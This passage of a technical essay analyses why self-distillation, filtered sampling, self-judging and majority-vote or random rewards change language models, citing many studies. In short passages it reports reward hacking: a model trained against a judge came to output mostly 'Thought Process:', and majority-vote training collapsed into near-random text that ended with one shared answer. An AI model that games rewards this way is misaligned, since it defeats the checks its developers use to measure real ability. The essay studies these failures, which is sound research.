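Average scores also hid losses on individual problems. Xu and colleagues tested models on 1,163 maths problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the original model. They counted a problem as lost if the model solved it in at least half of 128 attempts before training and in less than about 41% afterwards. Training on solutions with correct answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems. With the majority-vote filter, it lost 88. Repeated tests of a model without this training typically gave 8 apparent losses, and more than half the losses after training were larger than any change in those tests. The loss rate would probably be lower on an ordinary set of problems, because changes are easiest to see on problems of this difficulty.

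A model can also appear to learn without further training. In one test, Qwen3-8B failed 25 AIME problems in all 128 attempts. When the experimenters repeated the test, it solved 7 of them, each in a single lucky attempt.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most probable token, did not solve the problem. When the experimenters tested the model twice on 200 problems with one attempt each, it solved 9 problems only in the first test and 6 only in the second. Most of these changes came from how the server handled many requests together, which slightly alters the computation. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing an untrained copy repeatedly to find out how much its results vary before crediting training with a change.

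### How much the original model could already do

The selection view has its strongest support in programming, where filtering for correctness accounted for the gains and more precise filters produced larger gains. In maths and science, some improvement remained when Lee and Liang removed the filter. The filter's contribution is harder to measure in these subjects because the differences between results with and without it are close to the variation between training runs. Even where filtering clearly helps, it may mainly make a model more reliable at producing correct answers it already gave occasionally.

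Some of the pass@k results fit this explanation. Singh and colleagues found that their largest model improved at every number of attempts they tested, usually most on the first attempt. The model had become more reliable without losing coverage within that range of attempts.

Zhou and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with four games for which the original fine-tuned model produced no working project in 32 attempts. The model trained with the strict filter succeeded on all four, which looked like a new ability. They then gave the original fine-tuned model 512 attempts at each game.

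| Game | Success rate before filtered training | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 53% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 25% |

The earlier model could already produce a working version of every game, though rarely. It would have needed 25 to 35 attempts to match the later model's chance of success in one.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, selection did little to help Qwen3-8B with problems it rarely solved. If a model solves a training problem once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including a correct solution, so the filter usually has nothing to keep. Training on the larger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 rarely solved test problems, compared with 0 to 2 for training on the model's own, so Qwen3-8B could learn more than it did from its own filtered solutions. The evidence is weaker for the ten problems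 that it never solved in 1,408 attempts. Across all runs, the larger model's solutions helped with five of them and the model's own with two, a difference that could be due to chance. Three short rounds of training also can't establish a permanent limit.

A skill that a model shows only rarely in one round may become common enough to select in the next. In Zhou and colleagues' first round, working projects passed the strict filter for 48 of the 111 training games, and by the third round they did so for 101. The team also repeated the first round with the same number of working projects, taken from a later model. The success rate on unfamiliar kinds of game was 22.4%, compared with 13.6% when the projects came from the original fine-tuned model. Filtering alone can therefore extend a model's practical range over several rounds, as long as each round produces at least a few correct answers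 to the harder problems.

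## Is changing how samples are drawn a form of selection?

The programming results so far favour the selection view, but Zhang and colleagues obtained large programming gains without checking any solutions. They changed only the temperature and truncation settings used to draw the samples. Either correct examples matter less than the selection view implies, or these settings partly act as a filter.

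### Gains without a checker

Zhang and colleagues used about 10,000 competitive programming problems for simple self-distillation. Their main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from early 2025, with ten attempts at each. The thinking models in the table and GPT-OSS-20B write out long reasoning before they answer.

The last column compares the trained model with the best score that the original model reached when the experimenters tuned its test temperature.

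| Model | Temperature for training samples | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Lead over best-tuned original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% | not given |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% | 55.3% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% | 68.2% | 1.1 |
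| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% | 74.4% | not given |

The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature the experimenters tried, so better test settings can't explain its improvement after training. They might explain part of the gain in GPT-OSS-20B, because the experimenters tested the original without truncation and the trained version with it. That part may be small, since *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found that truncation at test time gave no improvement at temperatures of 0.7 or 1 on models whose accuracy holds up as the temperature rises.

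Coverage improved along with reliability. In all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose by more than pass@1, and for Qwen3-30B-Instruct it went from 53.5% to 71.6%. The gains were largest on hard problems, where that model's pass@1 rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. The experimenters searched for good temperatures on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, which may have inflated the main result. On 374 older problems, the gain was 8.5 points instead of 12.9.

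Outside programming, the two 30B models changed little, but some smaller ones got worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME maths problems. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, because it often answered a maths question with a block of code.

### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right. After "if n ==", for example, the model usually gives the correct value the highest probability, but many wrong tokens share the rest. At a fork, several tokens are reasonable, as when a function could begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure.

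Tuning the temperature at test time can only find a compromise, because one temperature applies to every position. A temperature low enough to keep out wrong tokens at the locks makes the model take the same branch at nearly every fork, and raising it so that the model explores more branches brings the wrong tokens back.

Training on truncated samples can affect locks and forks differently, because the same top-p threshold may keep one or two tokens at a lock and four or five at a fork. Once the model has learned to avoid the tokens that truncation removed, a high temperature does less damage at locks.

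A toy model shows the effect. Success requires a good first step, the right choice at one fork and the right token at three locks. Before training, the model gives the right token at each lock a probability of 75%. Training on samples drawn at temperature 0.9 with a top-p of 0.85 raises this to 94.8%, so the chance of passing all three locks, with no truncation at test time, rises from 42% to 85%. With a top-p of 0.8 and the best test temperature for each version, training raises overall success from 8.3% to 13.8% and the best temperature from 0.64 to 2.09.

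The training loss leads to the same account. At each position, let K be the probability that the model gives to the tokens that survive truncation. Let T be the sampling temperature, and q the probabilities from which the software draws the training token. The cross-entropy loss then equals

−log K + (1 − T) × H + T × KL(q ‖ p′) + constant

where H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the surviving tokens, and p′ is the model's own distribution over those tokens after applying temperature T. The terms have different effects:

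- The first term removes the tail. It shrinks as the model moves probability to the surviving tokens.
- The second reshapes the distribution over the survivors. Training makes it more even if T is above 1 and more concentrated if T is below 1.
- The third keeps the model aligned with the original model's preferences among the survivors.

In the earlier "Your essay is" example, a temperature of 2 with top-k set to 2 removes "brilliant", which had a probability of 10%. The terms then have these values:

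| Term | Before training | After a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tail removal | 0.105 | 0 |
| Reshaping | −0.664 | −0.686 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0.007 |
| Constant | 1.357 | 1.357 |
| Total loss | 0.798 | 0.678 |

Removing the tail accounts for most of the fall in this example. At temperature 1 without truncation, the first two terms disappear and the third starts at its minimum, so the gradient is zero, as before.

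### When most of the samples are useless

To test whether sample quality mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on solutions drawn at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the solutions contained no extractable code. Some began as sensible Python and then turned into a jumble of languages. The final training loss was 11.29. Guessing at random among the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.9, so much of the training text was close to noise.

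The trained model still reached 48.1%, compared with 42.4% for the original, and its pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 64.0%. This was the best of 100 combinations of training checkpoint and test temperature, which exaggerates the gain. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model. With ten attempts at each of 131 problems, the standard error from sampling is at most about 1.4 points.

Selection for correct programs can't easily explain this result. Raising the temperature gave more weight to improbable solutions, most of which were worthless.

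The lock-and-fork account doesn't easily explain this result either, because training without truncation doesn't remove the tail. By the mathematics in the same work, a model that fitted the temperature-2 samples perfectly would behave at a test temperature of 0.9 exactly as the original model does at 1.8 (2 × 0.9). Tuning the original model's temperature should then have produced the same gain, but its best score was 43.5%. The tuning used a stricter top-p, which may explain some of the difference. The trained model probably also failed to fit its data perfectly and learned something else from them, possibly a useful format, since about 37% of the samples contained reasoning followed by code.

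### Sampling settings as weights

Like a filter, temperature and truncation change how much weight each output receives in training. If developers could draw whole answers at temperature T, an answer with probability p would appear with a frequency proportional to p^(1/T). This equals p × p^(1/T − 1), so the answer's weight is p^(1/T − 1). At a temperature of 0.5, the weight is p, so an answer that is ten times as probable gets ten times the weight. At a temperature of 2, the weight is 1/√p, which gives rarer answers more weight. Truncation gives discarded tokens a weight of zero and multiplies the probabilities of the remaining tokens by the same factor, which is 1.11 if their combined probability was 90%.

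These weights can be used in the Price equation like any others, but they depend on the model's own probabilities, not on whether an answer is right. Truncation removes mostly errors where the model's most probable token is usually right, as at a lock, so it acts as a filter that needs no checker. But it reinforces mistakes where the model is confidently wrong.

Real software applies temperature to one token at a time, and this can produce very different results from the whole-answer formula. At each position, the software rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so an answer with n tokens has the weight

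p^(1/T − 1) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where each Z is the sum of the probabilities at that position after raising each to the power 1/T. With whole answers, a single constant replaces this product. At temperatures below 1, Z is smallest where the model is least certain. Sampling token by token therefore gives extra weight to answers that pass through uncertain positions.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are flattering ones that begin with "Brilliant" and continue in one of ten equally likely ways. The other 90% begin with "The" and continue in one of 900 equally likely ways. Each flattering answer then has a probability of 1%, and each of the others 0.1%.

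| How the answers are drawn | Share that flatter |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5, one token at a time | 1.2% |
| Temperature 0.5, whole answers | 52.6% |

Lowering the temperature on whole answers makes flattery more common, because each flattering answer is more probable than any single answer without flattery. Lowering it token by token makes flattery rarer, because "The", which begins the answers without flattery, is the more likely first word, and the number of possible endings doesn't affect that choice. The effect of a low temperature on a trait therefore depends on where in the answer the trait appears as well as how common it is.

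Mathematically, changing the sampling settings is a form of selection. The selection view still holds in a weaker version, where some outputs must receive more weight but nobody needs to know which are correct.

### Temperature 1 without truncation

The decisive control would be to repeat simple self-distillation with samples drawn at temperature 1 and no truncation. If the model still improved, the reason couldn't be that the sampling settings reweight its outputs.

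Zhang and colleagues included this setting in a search over training and test temperatures but did not discuss it separately. They report that the product of the two temperatures explains 75% of the variation among runs without truncation, and that results were best when this product was near 1.2. The best run with truncation scored 49.7%, above every run without it. Truncation seems to help, but this comparison doesn't show how much plain imitation achieves.

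Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, ran the control on agentic coding, where a model works through a software repository over many steps. Qwen3.5-4B made two attempts at each of 767 tasks, at temperature 1 with no truncation, and a copy of the model was trained on all the attempts. They call this simple self-distillation, but with these settings it is plain imitation. The copy solved 47.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, compared with 44.2% for the original. A model trained with GRPO, which rewarded successful attempts, solved 48.0%.

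Plain imitation came within five tasks of reinforcement learning. The evidence is weak, because one evaluation on 500 tasks has a standard error of up to 2.2 points and the gain over the original model was only 2.8 points. The tasks were also chosen because the original model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed them in three earlier attempts. This choice used information about correctness, but it did not favour right attempts over wrong ones.

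If the gain is real, repetition could be one cause. The 1,534 attempts were enough for only six updates of 256, so any longer training would have reused them. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) show the effect of reuse in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. Over five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions once each and trained it on its answers. They recorded the entropy of the model's predictions as it wrote, which falls as the model becomes more certain of each token.

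| Sampling and training | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Top-p of 0.95, two passes over the answers | 79.5% |
| No truncation, two passes | 85.6% |
| Top-p of 0.95, one pass | 94.4% |
| No truncation, one pass | about 100% |

Entropy stayed flat with both changes, as the zero-gradient result predicts, though this version was run with only one random seed. Two passes over half the answers kept 88.1%, so shorter training explains only part of the benefit of a single pass.

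The pushes cancel only for fresh samples, so they no longer cancel when training repeats the same ones. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards these particular answers, and training moves it further in the same direction. In the chance view, one answer per question is a population of one. Variety falls at every question, even though no kind of answer has an advantage on average.

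Something similar may have happened in simple self-distillation. If each batch of 32 held 32 solutions, the instruct models went through their training data nearly eight times and the thinking models about once. The two largest gains came from instruct models, but those two also had the highest sampling temperatures.

In the trivia experiment, truncation also sharpened the training set more as the model itself became sharper. With a top-p of 0.95, the software always picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 95%. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. Explicitly filtering for the model's confidence had a sharpening effect too. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept the half of the answers that the model was most confident in, and 83.0% of the entropy remained each round, compared with 88.1% for a random half.

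None of this sharpening made the model more accurate. Its score on multiple-choice questions went from 57.3% to 56.7% under the standard loop. The test counted only the highest-scoring option, so greater confidence alone could not have raised the score. But accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident.

### Lee and Liang's unfiltered programs

Lee and Liang also trained a model on unfiltered programs drawn with altered settings, and its score fell by 1.6 points. One reason may be their temperature of 0.8, which concentrates probability at forks, where programs need variety. Zhang and colleagues used a training temperature of 1.1 for a similar 4B thinking model, and its score rose by 3.3 points. Lee and Liang's settings did no such harm in maths, perhaps because most maths problems have a single right answer.

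This explanation is tentative. Llama gained 3.5 points from samples drawn at a temperature of 0.8, though with a much stricter top-p. Chance is another possible explanation, because Xu and colleagues' results varied widely between random seeds.

### Learning from a changed prompt

In context distillation, developers add instructions, a document or an answer to the prompt while the model writes, then train the model to produce the same text without the addition. This alters the training data without changing the sampling settings or discarding any outputs. For example, if an instruction not to flatter reduces flattery from 10% of answers to 2%, training on all of these answers with the instruction removed moves the model towards 2%.

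Recent versions train on probabilities as well as sampled text. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, set out their common structure. Two copies of the same model play different roles. The teacher sees the prompt plus some privileged context, such as a reference solution, and the student sees only the prompt. At every token, training reduces

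KL( teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities )

so the student learns to predict what the model would have written with the extra information.

Training compares the two copies on text that either one can write. If the teacher writes it, the text stays close to the privileged context and the copies disagree throughout, but the student practises on text it would not have produced. If the student writes it, the text soon drifts into generic statements, where the context makes little difference. Talaei and colleagues compared the two approaches on Wikipedia articles about recent natural disasters. With teacher-written text, the student reached 78% accuracy using about a fifth as many training tokens as with student-written text, but student-written text led to a higher final score. In their own method, the student writes and the teacher takes over wherever the two disagree strongly.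 This nearly matched the accuracy of student-written text with 38% to 69% fewer tokens.

Privileged context usually brings in outside information, but it can also come from the model's own attempts. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each maths problem several times. If at least half the attempts agreed on an answer, one of those attempts became the teacher's privileged context, and the student trained on the attempts that disagreed. The procedure uses selection to choose the context for context distillation. With thinking off, average scores on five maths tests rose by 8.5% for Qwen3-4B and 10.7% for Qwen3-8B. With thinking on, they rose by about 2%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several checkpoints.

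### Is any gap enough?

These methods suggest a broader view than the selection view, in which a model changes because its training data differ from what it would write by itself, and selection is only one way to create that difference. Zhang and colleagues argue along these lines when they compare their method with reinforcement learning. Both move a model away from the fixed point of plain imitation, reinforcement learning by rewarding outputs and their method by altering the distribution that the model learns to match.

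| Source of the gap | What determines an output's weight | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness filter | Whether it passes | Answer key or tests |
| Temperature | The model's own probabilities | None |
| Truncation | The rank of each token | None |
| Extra context | How far the context raises or lowers its probability | Whatever the context contains |

The two positions are hard to separate mathematically, because almost any difference between the new samples and the original model's outputs can be expressed as weights on those outputs. The only exception is text that the original model would never write. In the context distillation example, flattering answers fall from 10% to 2%, so their average weight is 0.2. If every such weight counts as selection, the selection view is true by definition. It can be tested only if it specifies where the weights come from, such as a check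 for correctness.

Few predictions follow from the gap position alone, since a gap can harm as easily as help. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, giving the teacher copy a full solution to each maths problem. Average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7% when both teacher and student were in thinking mode, and to 36.6% when only the student was.

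The opposite pairing, a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student, raised the model's score in thinking mode to 56.2%. When the experimenters removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, the score was still 55.4%, so most of the gain had come from the difference in reasoning style rather than the solution. The initial divergence between teacher and student did not predict whether a model would improve.

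The main method of Light and colleagues presents the opposite difficulty, because it produces a sizeable gain from a very small gap. After each attempt at a coding task, the model writes a short explanation of a decision it made and the evidence for or against it. It then trains only on the explanation, with the attempt still in the prompt, so this is not context distillation. Light and colleagues kept both successes and failures, sampled the explanations at a temperature of 0.9 without truncation, and trained on each explanation once.

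Training on fresh samples drawn under an unchanged prompt should not change the model on average, whatever lessons the samples contain. Apart from sampling luck and minor details of the procedure, the only remaining source of change is the slightly lowered temperature. Yet the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, and it rose just as much when the prompt left out the final test results. Light and colleagues suggest that explaining an experience refines the model's understanding of it. The lower temperature may instead have sharpened the model's reasoning in general. Sampling the explanations at temperature 1 would help distinguish the two possibilities.

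## Must the selecting signal carry information?

If selection drives the change, the content of the selecting signal should matter. A signal can be informative, as when a program passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. It can also echo the model by favouring whatever the model already tends to write, or be noise, like a coin toss for each answer. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its answers. If a reader who dislikes flattery chose which answers the model trained on, flattery would become rarer. Choosing by a vote for the most common kind of answer would also make it rarer, but only because flattery is in the minority. Choosing by coin toss would leave the expected rate at 10%.

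### Models that judge their own answers

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. One model both writes the answers and scores them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeats the method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 5,000 prompts per round:

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores each answer out of five against a written rubric. It does this 11 times, and the software averages the scores.
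3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to each prompt form a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

Meta-rewarding also has the model compare two of its own judgments of the same answer and pick the more accurate one. In the first two rounds, DPO also trains the model on these pairs of judgments, so training covers judging as well as writing.

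The judge tends to give higher scores to long answers, which would make answers longer every round. To prevent this, the experimenters grouped answers with similar scores and treated each group as a tie. They used the shortest answer in the top group as the preferred one and the longest in the bottom group as the rejected one. Suppose the scores for a prompt run from 2.0 to 4.6 and each group covers a tenth of that range. An answer that scored 4.4 is then chosen over one that scored 4.6 if it is shorter.

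The table shows how often GPT-4, as an outside judge, chose the model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The starting model had already learned to judge from human rankings, so the signal contained some outside information. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 27.3% and 29.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The benefit of training the judge is therefore less certain there.

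Training the judge also made it more lenient. When the model compared two judgments, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When nearly every answer scores close to the maximum, there is little variation in the scores to select on.

By the fourth round, GPT-4 agreed with the judge's choice of best and worst answers in 64.5% of cases, or 64.4% without the extra judge training. Random choice would give 50%, so the signal was informative but weak.

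Later experiments show that a model can learn to exploit a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one case, a separate judge model tended to accept answers that opened with generic reasoning phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs came to consist of the words "Thought Process:".

### Choosing better than one writes

A model can improve by choosing among its own answers if it judges answers better than it writes them. Yuda Song and colleagues formalised this difference in 2025 as the generation-verification gap. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues expect a positive gap in maths and games, where a correct solution can be hard to find but relatively easy to check.

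Suppose a model solves 40% of problems. When it judges its own solutions, it accepts 70% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 58% of its solutions, and 48.3% of those are correct. Selection has raised the share of correct solutions by 8.3 percentage points, which is the selection term of the Price equation when the trait is correctness. A judge that accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate would not raise the share at all, however strict it was.

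Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) call the resulting change sharpening, because training concentrates probability on the answers the model itself rates highest. The rating can simply be the probability the model assigns to the answer.

Like any selection, sharpening can only favour answers the model already produces. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 40% of attempts, and the correct answer is its most common one for six of the problems. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, because the model now always solves those six problems and never solves the other four.

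### Majority votes as rewards

A majority vote applies this idea without a separate judging step. The model attempts a problem many times, and every attempt whose final answer is the most common one earns a reward of 1. In 2025, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues used such a vote in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test problems themselves without showing it the solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9% to 40.2%.

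At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Both can be true because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose 4 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 2 are correct, and the other 58 give scattered wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong answer, but those 58 attempts still correctly receive zero reward. The signal isn't useful for this problem, though, because only wrong answers are rewarded. Any improvement has to come from problems where the majority is right.

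Shafayat and colleagues used majority-vote rewards to train the same model on three collections of maths problems, then tested it on other competition problems. At its peak, the model's accuracy was about double the starting level. With two of the collections, it essentially matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy improved at the same rate at first, then peaked after 400 to 600 steps and collapsed.

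During the collapse, the training reward jumped while test accuracy fell. The model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This strategy is optimal under a majority vote, because when all attempts agree, they all earn the reward, whether or not they are right. The vote had been informative only while agreement correlated with correctness. Xu and colleagues' majority-vote reinforcement learning runs broke down into repetition, possibly for a similar reason.

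Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay this:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy. A single answer for every problem no longer earns full reward under this scheme.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, either by true accuracy or by how strongly the attempts agreed.

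Other rewards that models derive from their own outputs have the same problem as voting. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey compared several self-derived rewards, and all of them eventually led to collapse when training used a large set of problems. Even in the most stable settings, this happened by roughly 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. These rewards apply no outside standard, like publication that mirrors existing text in Riis's theory.

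Training can do damage before a collapse without lowering average scores. Across three models in another study, training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable and only 0.7% newly solvable, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. Such losses are an expected effect of sharpening on problems where the most common answer is wrong. A modest outside check can help a lot. When the majority answer also had to pass a proof check in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, average scores on nine benchmarks were close to those from training with true answers (for example, 35.40 compared with 35.56).

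### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested signals that should have been useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
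| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Other model families responded differently. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

In theory, a coin toss has no expected effect. Because the reward R is independent of the answer y, the average update in REINFORCE splits into two factors:

average of R × ∇ log p(y) = (average of R) × (average of ∇ log p(y)) = 0

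The second factor is zero, as it was for plain imitation. In terms of the Price equation, an independent reward has zero covariance with every trait, including correctness, length and flattery. It doesn't select for correctness even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and so penalises the unrewarded answers, which are just as likely to be correct.

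In a single batch, reward will still covary by chance with features of the answers. Suppose we reward a random half of 2,048 answers, and 65% of all the answers contain Python code. The share of rewarded answers with code will also average 65%, but in any one batch it will typically be off by about one percentage point. The model should therefore drift, with some runs improving and others getting worse.

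Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a more general result. Training a model twice with the same random draws but different answer keys produces exactly the same model both times, because neither the rewards nor the updates depend on the key. The reward therefore carries no information about which answers are correct, and any consistent improvement must have another source.

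The visible change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was that it wrote Python code more often while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. These were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for those without, this increase would explain about 10 points of the 21.4-point gain.

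The model could also make this switch without training. When Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Much of the gain from random rewards therefore reflects an ability the Qwen model already had. It is unclear why noise would bring out this ability, and researchers have proposed three main explanations.

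### Clipping in the update rule

GRPO can make several updates with the same batch of answers. At each update, it divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping cancels the effect of any reward or penalty that would move this ratio further past a limit, typically 0.8 or 1.2. Only penalties have an effect when the ratio is above 1.2, and only rewards have an effect when it is below 0.8.

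With random rewards, updates made while a token's probability is between the limits cancel on average, but those made when it is beyond them don't. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two tokens. A token that starts at a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so clipping affects it about equally in both directions. One that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Clipping can therefore reverse a large fall in its probability but never a rise, and the token tends to become more common. Random rewards combined with clipping would thus favor tokens the model already finds likely, much as a low sampling temperature does.

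Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, and none of these runs reproduced the improvement within 650 steps. But with other random seeds, training without clipping sometimes improved the model and sometimes made it worse. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, then attributed the gains to clipping in a February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary random part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

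The size comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because, as with selection and drift, a consistent bias eventually outgrows random changes. A bias one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17², or 289, updates if it always acted in the same direction. The ratio of 17 is a minimum, though, so catching up could take much longer. The contradictory results without clipping are a more serious problem for this explanation, although outcomes varied widely between runs in both studies. Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's outputs less varied, as expected of an echo, but accuracy could improve whether variety fell or rose.

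### Test problems seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help Qwen recall problems it has already seen. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue.

| Test | Model | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
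| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 2% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 1% |

The Qwen model had evidently seen many of the older problems. Clipping could then help it retrieve the memorized answers, because their tokens already had high probabilities. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which the model shifts from reasoning to retrieval.

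Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps to test models on problems they couldn't have seen. Rewards for accurate answers produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none. Rewarding inaccurate answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, since the accurate rewards depended on how close an answer was and the random ones were all or nothing. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the 2024 AIME problems, random rewards added 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, the rewards that weren't based on true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

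Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 may not come from better problem-solving. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat template. Much of the improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its accuracy without the template.

Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also improved a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. However, they acknowledge that both the base model and DeepSeek-R1 had been exposed to MATH-500. They also note that a smaller Qwen-Math model didn't achieve similar gains, although it had probably been exposed to the test. This shows that exposure isn't enough to produce such gains, but it doesn't show that they can occur without exposure.

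Mao and colleagues provide better evidence that contamination isn't the complete explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems and the smaller OLMo-2 model, whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Random rewards raised one version's accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, which stored test answers can't explain because the problems were new. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

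### The starting model and its prompts

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from wrongly assigned rewards. Suppose c of the G attempts at a problem are correct. Compared with perfect rewards, random ones reduce the total push towards the correct attempts by an average of

c × (G − c) / G

With 16 attempts, this loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the formula is symmetrical, so a model with only 2 correct attempts also loses 1.75. The loss also equals the entire push that perfect rewards would have supplied, so on average nothing remains to improve a model of any strength. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

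Their experiments do suggest that the starting model matters. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. Two stronger models improved steadily at first on the same problems.

Mao and colleagues separated the model that wrote the answers from the one that learned from them. They used two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on curated, task-focused text. Each version wrote a set of answers, and both then trained on each set with identical random rewards.

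| Wrote the answers | Trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards. Since the covariance between rewards and correctness was identical for both learners, the difference must come from how each responded to its training data, which is a transmission bias. The average results are a fairer measure of what noise can do than the best runs, because picking runs by their test scores uses the correct answers as a filter.

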